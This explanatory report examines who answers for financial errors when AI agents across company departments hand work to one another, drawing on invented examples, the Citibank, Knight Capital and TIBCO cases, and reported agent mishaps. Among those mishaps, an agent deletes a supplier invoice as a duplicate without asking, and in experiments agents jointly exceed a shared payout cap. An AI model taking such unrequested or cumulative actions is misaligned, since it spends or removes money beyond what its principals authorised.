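# Accountability when handoffs between AI agents inside a company cause a financial error

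## What is a handoff between company agents, and what does accountability for it mean?

Companies have begun to give financial work to AI agents, software systems built on a large language model that carry out multi-step jobs by calling tools and other systems. One agent may enter supplier invoices for the accounts department, while another reviews the contracts of a firm the company wants to buy. When departments connect their agents, one department's mistake can pass through several others before money leaves the bank or a recommendation reaches the board, even if every agent stays within its permissions. Accountability here concerns which people and units must answer for the result.

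In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a model that repeatedly plans a step, acts with its tools and observes the outcome. A program that sends text through a language model once and stops is not an agent under this definition. This matters for accountability because the people who set up an agent fix its goal and permissions but let it choose many of its steps.

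### Handoffs and the orchestration layer

Software developers use "handoff" narrowly. In OpenAI's developer documentation, *Handoffs* uses the term for one agent delegating a task to another, as when a customer-service agent transfers a request to a refund agent. A companion page, *Orchestration and handoffs*, contrasts this with a managing agent that calls specialists as tools and keeps "ownership" of the reply. Ownership in this sense determines only which agent writes the reply, not who in the company is accountable for it.

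A handoff, in the broad sense needed for financial errors, is the point at which one agent passes data, a task or a decision to another agent or to a person. The definition includes data because an error can spread even when an agent passes on only a number. For example, a handoff occurs when one agent writes a currency code into a shared record and another department's agent reads it the next morning, or when an agent gives a manager a summary to approve.

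The orchestration layer is the software that decides which agent acts next and what information it receives. It may follow fixed rules or be an agent itself. In an example from KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026), an orchestrator agent assigns invoice matching, research into discrepancies and messages to suppliers to three specialised agents, then routes the resolved case to final approval. The layer matters when something goes wrong because an agent cannot check information it does not receive. KPMG warns that even an agent with the right information may rely on another's flawed output because checking that output is outside its task.

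It is uncertain how many companies run such chains. Long chains between departments still seem to be mostly at the planning stage, while handoffs through shared records are already common. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms, including insurers and financial companies, and by mid-2026 had not seen any deliberately connect agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. Agents interacted mostly through shared documents, calendars and code. However, *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes splitting the handling of supplier bills among separate agents for invoice capture, invoice validation, payment proposal and payment execution.

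### How a company pays a supplier

A purchase begins when a department requests goods. Someone with authority to spend approves the request, and the company sends the supplier a purchase order stating what it wants and at what price. The warehouse records what arrives. The invoice goes to accounts payable, the team that handles bills, which enters it in the accounting system and performs the three-way match. The Washington State Auditor's Office's *Accounts Payable Guide* (2021) describes this as comparing quantities and price on the purchase order, the receiving document and the invoice.

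Agents now do part of the work of processing invoices. Uniqus Consultech's *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026) sets out a workflow in which agents extract the fields of an invoice, match it to the order and the receipt, and flag anomalies. Routine invoices move on to a payment proposal, and exceptions go to people. After approval, the treasury department, which manages the company's cash, releases the money.

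Payments also depend on the supplier file, which holds each supplier's name, bank details and usual currency. A clerk who could both add suppliers and process their bills could pay an invented one, and the Washington State Auditor's Office treats adding suppliers as a conflicting duty for accounts payable. Another unit therefore keeps the file, often a shared-services centre that does administrative work for the whole company. This arrangement follows separation of duties, the rule that no single party may both prepare and approve a sensitive transaction. The rule is one reason a payment passes through so many departments.

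### An invented payment

In a hypothetical case, a company that keeps its books in dollars orders equipment from a Japanese supplier for 4,800,000 yen, or 32,000 dollars at 150 yen to the dollar. The goods arrive and the invoice is correct, but the company pays 4,800,000 dollars, which is 4,768,000 dollars too much.

The payment system defaults to dollars if the invoice record has no currency or the supplier record lists dollars. Both conditions hold here. The process contains four faults.

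| Agent or person | Fault |
|---|---|
| Supplier-data agent (shared services) | Lists dollars as the supplier's currency |
| Invoice agent (accounts payable) | Records the number 4,800,000, leaves the currency field empty and reports a match, since the order shows the same number |
| Payment agent (treasury) | Prepares the payment without checking the amount against the order |
| Human approver | Reads only the word "matched" and approves |

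No agent exceeded its permissions. The word "matched" was accurate for the comparison the invoice agent made, which was between two numbers without their currencies. This gap is easy to overlook in a control written for domestic bills. For instance, the University of Pennsylvania (1986) has its staff check invoices for unit price, quantity, "dollar amount", goods received against goods ordered, and payment terms. The phrase "dollar amount" already specifies the currency.

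Reid and colleagues describe a similar error. A chatbot sends a booking agent a free-text request for a contractor's flight to Sydney, without the departure airport or class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive flying from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. They propose a structured handoff, a form with fixed fields, so that the booking agent detects any empty fields and asks for the missing details. The invented payment suggests a limit to this remedy. The invoice record had a visibly empty currency field, but the receiving system had a rule for filling it, so it did not stop.

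### An invented acquisition memo

When a company considers buying another, its staff prepare a memo for the executives or directors who will decide. Lawyers review the target's contracts for obligations that a buyer would inherit, such as loans and guarantees. Analysts build a financial model that projects the target's revenue, costs and cash. The valuation uses those projections to estimate what the whole business is worth. The company will still owe its debts after the shares are sold, so the valuation then subtracts debt and adds any spare cash to reach a price for the shares. The contract review therefore directly affects the price through the debt figure.

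In the invented case, the target business is worth 900 million dollars and has no spare cash. The contract-review agent finds a debt of 45 million but leaves it out of its summary. The valuation agent works from that summary, so it subtracts 120 million of debt instead of 165 million. The memo supports a price of 780 million when the right figure is 735 million.

This error is harder to notice than the yen payment because a summary that leaves out a debt looks just like the summary of a company without one, while an empty currency field is visibly empty. There are also more steps before it can cause a loss, since people still have to decide on the purchase and negotiate the price.

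Published experiments have produced the same kind of omission, though not with acquisition memos. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a sales workflow in which the pricing committee had not yet approved a discount. In one run, a finance manager said only that they were personally inclined to support 18 percent off. A later summary left out that reservation, the customer database recorded the request as reviewed, and the email to the customer presented the discount as approved. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email misstated whether the discount had been approved or submitted for approval. Wrong information appeared at a handoff in 96 cases, and later steps caught 60 of them. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested what happens to fixed restrictions when one agent passes work to the next. In one condition involving a summary, the restriction lost its force in 34.2 percent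 of 120 runs, and the forbidden action followed in 30.8 percent. These results support the mechanism behind the memo example, but they do not show how often a real deal team would lose track of a debt this way.

### Four senses of responsibility

Several people can give different answers about who is responsible for the missing 4,768,000 dollars without contradicting one another. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating causal responsibility, responsibility that comes with a role, legal liability and moral responsibility. For a financial error inside a company, the useful division leaves out moral responsibility, widens liability to cover any duty to bear the loss, and adds the duty to explain.

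The broadest sense is having caused the error. Porter and colleagues require only that someone or something be *a* cause, not the main one, so software can qualify as readily as a person. The usual test is whether the outcome would have happened anyway, but the yen payment shows how that test can fail. If only the supplier record had been correct, the empty currency field would still have produced a payment in dollars, and if only the currency field had been filled in, the supplier record would still have done so. Shared services and accounts payable can therefore each truthfully say that their own fault made no difference. The political theorist Dennis Thompson points out in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that if this excuse works for one party, it works for all, and nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no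 other sufficient action been present. Both faults meet that test. The missing check in treasury meets even the usual test, because comparing the payment with the yen order would have stopped it. The company is therefore left with several causes in this sense, and needs separate methods to single out one step.

Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties, since it is neither a moral agent nor a legal person. The invoice agent had the task of recording the invoice, but any duty to ensure the record was correct belonged to people. The relevant people here are the control owner, who is the named person answerable for whether a particular check works, and the process owner, who is answerable for a whole process, such as purchase to payment, across departments. If treasury assumed that the match in accounts payable covered the currency, while accounts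 payable assumed that treasury compared amounts before release, then the check had no owner, and the failure lies with whoever divided up the work.

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) reports that the common core of accountability is having to explain what happened to someone with a legitimate claim on the work. Scholars agree on little else about the word. A review cited in the paper found 113 distinct conceptions of it in 217 articles on non-governmental organisations. The process has three phases: one side gives an account, the other questions it, and a judgment follows, possibly with a sanction. Cranefield and Oren want software agents to take part, and an agent could certainly supply material for the account. The judgment phase fits agents badly because, as Reid and colleagues point out, dismissal and liability do not deter them. A person therefore has to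 answer for the error, even if that person was not at fault. For example, a treasurer may have to explain to the finance chief a payment that went wrong largely in shared services.

Accountability can also mean bearing the loss, which may fall on yet another party. The company is short of the money until the supplier returns it, and its units may still argue over whose budget covers the shortfall. In the memo example, there is a loss only if the company buys at an inflated price. The company then bears it as the buyer, whichever department's agent left out the debt. An agent has no budget and, according to Porter and colleagues, no legal liability. Units can also agree in advance to share a loss without settling who was to blame, which is one reason to keep bearing the loss separate from the other three senses of accountability.

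### Many hands, and a chain without a mistake

Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. In a later essay, he argued that blaming only individuals can punish people who could not have prevented the result, while blaming only the organisation treats all its members alike, whatever each of them did. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) extends the problem to chains of AI agents, in which the orchestrator has nominal authority but little visibility into the other agents' reasoning, and those agents control their own steps without the wider context.

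Both invented examples contain faults that an investigator could point to, but a scenario from the accounting and consulting firm PwC has none. In *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, Acciarri and Sullivan (2026) imagine a technology company with agents on four business platforms. An agent on Salesforce prepares quotes, and when a deal closes it triggers an agent on Oracle that posts the revenue. An agent on SAP buys the outside services needed to fulfil the contract, and one on Workday updates sales commissions. Each acts within its permissions, but revenue and commissions go through before the outside costs are fully visible, and no person reviews the economics of the whole deal. After nine months, an internal audit finds 87 cases in which the commission exceeded the deal's margin. Access reviews had passed throughout because the conflict of duties existed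 only across the platforms. Acciarri and Sullivan name no company and cite no records, and they use the scenario as an illustration to introduce practices that PwC recommends.

The pattern still has experimental support. Ma and colleagues gave five customer-service roles the power to compensate the same customer, each up to its own approval limit and all under a shared cap. The agents could look up earlier payments. They broke the cap in 47 of 60 runs (78 percent) with payments that were individually permitted, and all ten models tested did so at least once. Under stronger pressure to perform, the agents paid out more and checked the payment history less. The simulation was designed to expose this risk, so its breach rate should not be expected in a working company. More relevant to accountability, the researchers then changed the workflow's controls, kept the same model, and saw no breach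 in 20 new runs. If such a change is available, the people who can make it have the duty to prevent the loss, even when no single agent's action was wrong.

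## How was responsibility assigned in earlier failures of automated finance?

Errors spread through automated financial systems well before companies used AI agents. Three American cases are documented well enough to trace the error from one handoff to the next: Citibank's accidental repayment of a loan to Revlon in 2020, Knight Capital's trading loss in 2012, and a miscount of shares in the sale of the software company TIBCO in 2014. As in the yen payment, most of the people involved were doing their ordinary jobs within their authority.

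### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. In August 2020, five lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for part of a new one, so Revlon had to pay them the interest built up so far. For convenience, Revlon decided to pay interest to all the other lenders too. According to *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, Citibank meant to send out about $7.8 million in interest. It sent that plus about $894 million of its own money, the entire outstanding principal, which was not due until September 2023.

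The trouble began with a workaround in Flexcube, the program Citibank used for loans and wire payments. The easiest, and perhaps only, way to record the exchange was to enter it as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan. This triggered the interest payments to every lender. The employee then had to direct the principal to a "wash account", an internal account that kept the money inside the bank. Most payments in Flexcube went to outside parties, so the program sent money out by wire unless the user overrode that default. According to the bank's manual, the user had to tick three boxes to do so, labelled FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, and enter the wash account's number for each.

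Citibank required three people to approve such a transaction, a procedure it called "six-eye" review. Santhosh Ravi entered the payment and Arokia Raj checked it. Both worked for Wipro, an Indian contractor, but handled only Citibank matters and had Citibank email addresses. Vincent Fratta, a senior manager at Citibank in Delaware, was the final approver. Ravi set only the PRINCIPAL field to the wash account, and all three believed this was enough. Ravi wrote to Raj that the principal was going to the wash account, and Raj wrote the same to Fratta. Fratta answered, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

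The review confirmed that Ravi had entered the payment the way all three thought correct, but nobody compared that shared understanding with the manual. The second and third approvals therefore added almost no protection against this mistake. Two agents built on the same language model could fail together in a similar way.

Raj had one more chance to stop the payment when a warning appeared on his screen that funds "will be sent out of the bank". It didn't state an amount, and Raj expected the interest to leave the bank, so he clicked "yes". Like the word "matched" in the yen example, the warning was accurate but lacked the detail that would have exposed the error. Later that evening, Ravi circulated screenshots that listed $894 million of principal under "Amount Paid", which he assumed was the transfer to the wash account.

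Raj discovered the error at about nine the next morning, during a routine comparison of expected and actual payments. The team first blamed the software. Fratta told colleagues that Flexcube was "not working properly" and sent the technology staff screenshots of boxes he thought were ticked correctly. During the day, he learned that the program had worked as designed and that his team had left two fields unset. That afternoon, Citibank began asking the lenders to return the principal.

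Managers acting for about 200 lenders sent back roughly 385 million dollars. Ten others, acting for 126 lenders, refused to return about 500 million. They had a strong motive to keep the money, because Revlon was widely thought to be insolvent and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar.

### Whether the lenders could keep the money

Someone who pays money by mistake can usually get it back, but the lenders relied on an exception called the discharge-for-value rule. It allows a creditor who receives money from a third party in payment of a debt to keep it, even if the payment was a mistake, as long as the creditor misrepresented nothing and had no notice of the mistake.

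New York's highest court adopted the rule in *Banque Worms* in 1991. A client told its bank to repay a loan that was due and then changed the instruction, but the bank still wired nearly $2 million to the lender. The court let the lender keep the money, reasoning that a creditor who receives what it is entitled to "should not have to wonder whether it may retain the funds", and that businesses need wire transfers to be final.

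In 2021, the trial judge in the Citibank case, Jesse Furman, ruled for the lenders on this basis. Revlon owed them money, and each had received the exact amount outstanding. They had not induced the mistake, and Furman found that they had no notice of it. Four of the ten managers had looked into the payment before or around the time Citibank asked for it back, and had found that several of their clients had been repaid in full. Furman considered this a reasonable inquiry, and it had not revealed an error.

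The Second Circuit overturned the judgment in September 2022. It held that if the facts would lead a prudent person to inquire, New York law treats a recipient as knowing whatever a reasonable inquiry would have revealed. The court identified four warning signs, including that the lenders had not received the advance notice of early repayment to which the loan agreement entitled them. None of the ten managers had called Citibank or Revlon to ask about the payment.

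The court acknowledged a difficulty with this reasoning. A lender had no selfish reason to ask whether the payment was a mistake, because learning the truth could only cost it the money, so it is odd to call a lender imprudent for keeping quiet. The court answered that a hypothetical person who would suffer a loss if the payment was a mistake, and who could avoid that loss by asking, would have called to ask.

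The court also held that the lenders were not yet entitled to the money, because the loan had three more years to run, whereas the debt in *Banque Worms* was already due. *Down to the Wire*, by the law firm Seward & Kissel, explains that the ruling limits the defence to cases where the debt is already due and the recipient has no reason to suspect a mistake.

Neither court had to decide who was at fault inside Citibank, or how the bank and Wipro should share the blame, because the dispute was between the bank and the lenders. Citibank stood to bear the loss whichever employee had misunderstood the fields. The bank also had to explain the error to regulators, according to American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case*. The bank's chief executive, Jane Fraser, called the payment a "massive unforced error" and pointed to manual processes that needed automating.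 An automated process would have sent the same payment if the people who specified it had held the same belief about the PRINCIPAL field.

According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2021), Furman contrasted Citibank's rigorous checks on wires with the industry's loose controls over payment notices, and suggested that banks adopt a standard notice. In this case, though, the error was in the wires. Ravi and Raj's team had sent the lenders correct notices, which mentioned only interest, at about 5:30 p.m., shortly before the money left. If anyone had compared the total on those notices with the total of the wires before release, they would have seen the $894 million gap.

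### Knight Capital's forgotten code

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. Its customers' orders passed through several internal systems to a router, which split each large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the American markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces Knight's loss to changes the firm made years earlier.

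The router contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. The function could still run, but it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was filled.

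In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the code. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight bought about 3.5 billion dollars of shares it did not want and sold short about 3.15 billion dollars of others (that is, it sold shares it did not own, expecting to buy them later). Knight lost more than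 460 million dollars.

Knight's systems had produced warnings before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account, but that account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position came from. The technology team tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, but this made it worse because those servers began running Power Peg as well.

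The SEC applied its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges, and found breaches of several separate duties.

| Duty under the rule | What the SEC found at Knight |
|---|---|
| Block erroneous orders just before they reach the market | The router had no adequate control, such as a comparison of orders going out with orders coming in |
| Block orders that exceed the firm's capital limits | No firm-wide limit could stop orders automatically, and the main monitoring tool depended on people watching it |
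| Maintain a system of controls suited to the risks | Knight had no second check on new code for the router, no protocol for unused code and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system |
| Keep a written description of the controls | The document was incomplete and partly wrong |
| Review the controls regularly | The reviews did not consider whether the router could malfunction |
| Have the chief executive certify compliance each year | The certificate mentioned "processes" to comply, but did not certify that the controls complied |

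Knight also broke short-selling rules by marking short sales as ordinary ones and failing to arrange to borrow the shares. It agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

The SEC's order does not name the technician who missed the eighth server, and the technician faced no charge. The SEC dated the breaches from July 2011, more than a year before the loss, so Knight would have been breaking the rule even if the technician had copied the code correctly. The SEC also criticised how Knight responded to earlier mistakes. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly 7.5 million dollars. Knight fixed that problem without considering whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

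This case calls for caution because Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. The market access rule is also unusually specific, and it applies to brokers. A company that pays its suppliers has no equivalent list of duties for judging its agents.

### TIBCO's double-counted shares

The TIBCO case resembles the acquisition memo because a wrong figure passed from one organisation to the next and everyone relied on it. TIBCO put itself up for sale in 2014 with the investment bank Goldman Sachs as its adviser. *In re TIBCO Software Inc. Stockholders Litigation* (Bouchard, 2015) describes what followed. Bouchard headed Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many disputes about American companies.

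TIBCO and Goldman prepared a table of TIBCO's shares and sent it to the bidders. One line gave the total number of ordinary shares, and another listed about 4.1 million restricted shares, which employees had received but did not yet fully own. The total already included the restricted shares, but the table did not show this, so anyone who added up the lines counted them twice.

The error affected the price because the buyer, the private equity firm Vista, first decided how much it could pay for all the shares together, then divided that total by the number of shares to get a bid per share. The calculation included too many shares, which lowered the bid for each one.

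On the day of the final bids, TIBCO noticed a different mistake in the table, the omission of about 3.7 million shares. Goldman paused the bidding and sent out a corrected version, which still contained the double count. Vista reran its calculations and lowered its maximum bid from $24.25 to $23.97 per share. The correction may even have made the table seem more reliable, since the parties had just fixed an error in it.

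Vista won with a bid of $24 per share, which both sides thought came to $4.244 billion. Goldman used the same share count when it advised TIBCO's board that the price was fair. But the merger agreement contained the correct share count, which put the price at $4.144 billion. The difference came from 4,147,144 double-counted shares, worth about $99.5 million at $24 each. TIBCO's shareholders therefore received that much less than their board expected and Vista had been prepared to pay, and Vista's chief operating officer testified that he felt "pleasure" when he realised this.

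The error came to light eight days after the parties signed. TIBCO's lawyers had drafted a document for shareholders using the count in the merger agreement, and a Goldman employee noticed that the total "doesn't look right".

A shareholder sued and first asked the court to correct the contract so that Vista would pay the full 4.244 billion dollars. Although both sides had made the same mistake about the total, Bouchard refused because they had never agreed on a total. Vista had offered 24 dollars per share, TIBCO had accepted, and the contract recorded those terms accurately.

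The claim against the directors concerned what they did after the error was discovered. According to the complaint, they never asked Goldman how the error had happened, whose fault it was or whether Vista had relied on the wrong count. Bouchard called these allegations "troubling" and held that they could amount to gross negligence, a breach of the directors' duty of care. He still dismissed the claim because TIBCO's charter protected directors from paying damages for that kind of breach. The charter would not have protected them if they had acted in bad faith, but he saw no sign that they had. Renegotiating the price with Vista might have endangered a sale that already brought in about 97.5 percent of the expected amount, and reasonable directors could disagree about that risk.

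Goldman faced separate claims for its part in the error and for its conduct afterwards. The shareholder alleged that the bank committed malpractice by failing to find and correct the double count in time. Bouchard dismissed this claim. Goldman's client was a committee of TIBCO's board, and he concluded that California law would not let shareholders sue another party's financial adviser for negligence that caused only financial loss.

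Bouchard allowed a different claim to proceed, that Goldman had aided and abetted the directors' breach. On 15 October, Vista emailed Goldman the table it had used for its bid. Eight days later, the minutes of TIBCO's board still recorded that it was unknown whether Vista had used the wrong count. The complaint alleged that Goldman had kept the information to itself and had a motive to do so, because nearly all of its $47.4 million fee depended on the sale going through. Goldman strongly disputed this and maintained that it had told the board's lawyers. Bouchard had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, so his ruling was not a finding that Goldman had done anything wrong. Preliminary evidence in an earlier opinion from November 2014, the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re TIBCO Software Inc. Stockholders Litigation*, did indicate that by 23 October Goldman knew, and the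 board did not, that Vista had relied on the wrong count.

A revised complaint brought Vista back into the case (Montgomery, 2016, *Vista Back In Fight Over $100M Error In $4.2B Tibco Merger*). Goldman and Vista then agreed to settle with the former shareholders before trial, and Bouchard approved a settlement of $30.4 million (Montgomery, 2016, *$30.4M Tibco-Vista Merger Class Award Gets Del. Court OK*). The shareholders recovered less than a third of the difference.

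### Which records explained the errors

In each case, information contradicting the error existed before the damage was complete. Citibank's statements to lenders listed only interest, while its wires included principal. One part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete while the router kept trading. TIBCO's merger agreement and its share table implied different numbers of shares. Staff at Citibank and Goldman found the errors when they compared two figures that should have matched, and the SEC listed the lack of such a comparison among the faults in Knight's router.

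A mismatch shows that something is wrong, but investigators need other records to explain why. At Citibank, the screenshots showed which fields Ravi had set, the manual showed which he should have set, and the emails showed what each person believed. Without the emails, it would be hard to tell whether a checker had misunderstood the fields or never looked at them.

Explaining Knight's failure required records going back to 2005. The events of July and August 2012 explain why one server still had the old code, but that code failed to stop because of the change in 2005. For a company using agents, this suggests keeping a history of changes to the software and its instructions as well as a log of each transaction.

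In the TIBCO case, Vista had its calculations, Goldman had Vista's email, and the board had its minutes. The board did not learn that Vista had relied on the wrong count until the lawsuit brought these documents together. The same problem can arise within one company if each department keeps its own agent's records and nobody has access to all of them.

### First error, last approval or design of the controls

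None of the three cases ended with liability for the person who made the first error. Ravi was not a party to the Citibank case, the SEC did not charge Knight's technician, and the Delaware opinion does not identify who made the mistake in TIBCO's table. Final approval did not determine liability either. Fratta's approval did not affect whether the lenders could keep the money. TIBCO's directors had approved the sale based on the wrong count, but Bouchard thought it plausible that they were negligent in how they responded once they knew.

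Only Knight had to answer for the design of its controls, because a specific rule required brokers to have good ones. The court decided the Citibank appeal on what the lenders should have suspected and whether their loan was due. The surviving claim against Goldman concerned information it had allegedly failed to pass on. Legal responsibility in these cases therefore depended on which duty a claimant or regulator could invoke, and that duty was often only distantly related to the original mistake.

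Those who made the mistakes did not always bear the losses. Knight bore its own trading loss, and Citibank would have borne its loss if the trial ruling had stood. TIBCO's shareholders had no part in preparing the table, yet they bore most of the shortfall even after the settlement.

None of the three cases was a dispute between departments of the same company, so the rulings offer little guidance on how a company should divide responsibility internally. In the Citibank opinion, the court identified the person who entered the payment, the checker, the approver, the contractor, the manual and the default setting. To rule on who owned the 500 million dollars, it did not have to decide which of these the bank needed to fix, or whose budget should have covered the loss if the money had not come back.

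## What have AI agents got wrong with money so far?

There is much less public information about AI agents' mistakes with money than about the Citibank, Knight Capital and TIBCO cases. Most of it comes from the people who ran the agents, and the amounts involved are either small or hard to estimate.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

Lobstar Wilde was an experimental agent with a cryptocurrency wallet and an account on the social network X. In February 2026, its developer, Nik Pash, put $50,000 into the wallet. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and gave the wallet about 5 percent of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money online. On 22 February, a user asked for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus, and the agent sent its entire holding of about 52 million tokens.

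In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (writing as pashpashpash) traced the mistake to a crash. A tool name in the agent's conversation exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit, so the provider rejected every further request in that conversation. When a conversation gets long, the agent's software normally prompts the agent to save important facts to disk, then shortens the conversation by summarising it. The crash prevented both steps, and Pash had to start a new session.

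Files describing the agent's personality and tools survived, but the size of its token holding had appeared only in the lost conversation. Pash told the agent to read its old exchanges. It resumed sending tokens to beggars, but had no record of how many it already owned. It bought about $300 of tokens, checked its balance afterwards, found 52 million and assumed it had just bought them all. Comparing the balances before and after buying would have exposed the error.

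ForkLog reports another explanation from an X user, who suggested that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and misread a raw figure by a factor of a thousand. Pash's account is more convincing because he had the session records, although it rests on his word.

Reported values of the holding differ because the token's price was changing quickly. CoinMarketCap's *Lobstar price* lists a low of about 0.02 cents on 20 February and a high of about 1.5 cents on 23 February, a 73-fold rise in three days. The agent posted that it had given away "a quarter million dollars", and ForkLog also values the holding at about $250,000 when the agent sent it. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* gives $441,000 for the same moment, and Pash's title rounds that up to $450,000.

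All these figures multiply the number of tokens by a market price, but nobody could have sold 52 million tokens at that price. The recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, because such a large sale pushed the price down. This sale is the best evidence of what the tokens could have sold for that day, and it raised less than a tenth of the headline figure.

Accountability was simple in this case because Pash owned the wallet, set the permissions and restarted the agent. For a company, how the error happened matters more. A restart is a handoff from one session to the next, and the agent can lose any fact it didn't write down, even when no second agent is involved.

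### One agent supervising another's spending

The AI developer Anthropic let an agent called Claudius run a small shop in its offices. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, partly because staff talked it into discounts. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company added an agent called Seymour Cash as the shop's chief executive to supervise Claudius. In one message, Cash told Claudius that all financial decisions needed Cash's approval.

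Discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items halved. Cash refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. A manager who looked only at discounts would have thought the supervision was working.

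The shop started to make money, but Anthropic suspects this may have happened in spite of Cash. Cash's effect cannot be isolated because Anthropic also gave Claudius newer models and better tools. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to procedures, such as making Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

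An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so a person had to check every purchase. Most of the people testing the shop were Anthropic employees, many of whom were trying to trick it, so its approval rate is weak evidence about an ordinary accounts department.

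### A refund nobody was owed

Accounting Today's *Rogue agents*, from August 2026, collects mishaps that accounting specialists had with their own agents. Ellen Choi, who runs the consultancy Edgefield Group, asked an AI assistant called TARS to watch the revenue from her company's courses and report anything unusual. One firm had made several legitimate purchases that looked like duplicate payments. TARS recommended refunding them and prepared the reversal of thousands of dollars in real revenue.

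The refund did not go out, because TARS had no authority to act and Choi did not approve it. She then told the assistant to compare independent sources before recommending anything consequential, and to draft a confirmation email by default. The permission limit was the more dependable of the two protections in this case, because it worked even though the assistant's reasoning was wrong.

Aaron Harris, the technology chief of the accounting software company Sage, described a similar mistake by an agent with more freedom, which he had set to keep the books of a fictional company. When two invoices arrived from the same supplier, for the same amount and on the same day, the agent deleted one as a duplicate without asking. Harris thought the agent was right to be suspicious, but two identical deliveries can produce two identical invoices, and only someone who looks at the orders or asks the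 supplier can tell whether one is a duplicate.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

The best-documented case of a client getting money back over AI errors is relevant to the acquisition memo because it also involved written advice. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, for about 440,000 Australian dollars, to review the computer system behind automated welfare penalties. Deloitte's final report, dated July 2025, cited academic works that did not exist. A journalist asked the department about them on 22 August.

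Deloitte explained the cause in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released. At the end of the project, Deloitte's team had used generative AI for two publishing tasks: condensing an existing summary of a court case, and completing and formatting the citations. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. These were single text-processing tasks rather than the work of agents, but the output still passed from a tool to a human reviewer and then to a paying client.

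In correspondence released by DEWR (2025), Deloitte told the finance department that DEWR knew the "nature and cause" of the errors. DEWR replied that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed references but had never attributed them to AI. DEWR had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code. In its letter, it recorded that Deloitte had acknowledged not following its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

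DEWR demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, arguing that the payment depended on a report of professional quality. CFO Dive reported that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000, about 22 percent of the contract. Deloitte maintained that the errors did not change its findings or recommendations, so the refund compensated for poor quality rather than for a bad decision.

In its September letter, Deloitte said the review was in line with its training and policies. But in an October apology from its chief executive, Deloitte (2025) accepted responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Deloitte answered to its client as a firm, and the released letters do not identify which employee should have caught the errors. The corrections also took a long time. According to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025),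 an updated version in February 2026 replaced the one Deloitte had corrected in September.

### No public case across departments

No company seems to have published an account of a loss that AI agents from several of its departments caused together. The closest example is a hypothetical one from PwC, in which commissions exceed the margin on a deal.

This absence is only weak evidence that such chains are safe. Companies still seem to rarely connect different departments' agents deliberately, so such a loss has had few chances to occur. They also have little reason to publish one. If a supplier returns an overpayment, the only trace may be a correcting entry in the accounts, perhaps recorded as an ordinary processing mistake. The known cases came to light in unusual ways: Lobstar Wilde posted about its own error, an academic noticed Deloitte's false references, and Choi and Harris volunteered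 their stories.

The absence also doesn't support claims that large hidden losses are common. For now, the frequency of such errors in working companies is unknown, and evidence about how they spread has to come mainly from experiments.

### How an error gets through a handoff

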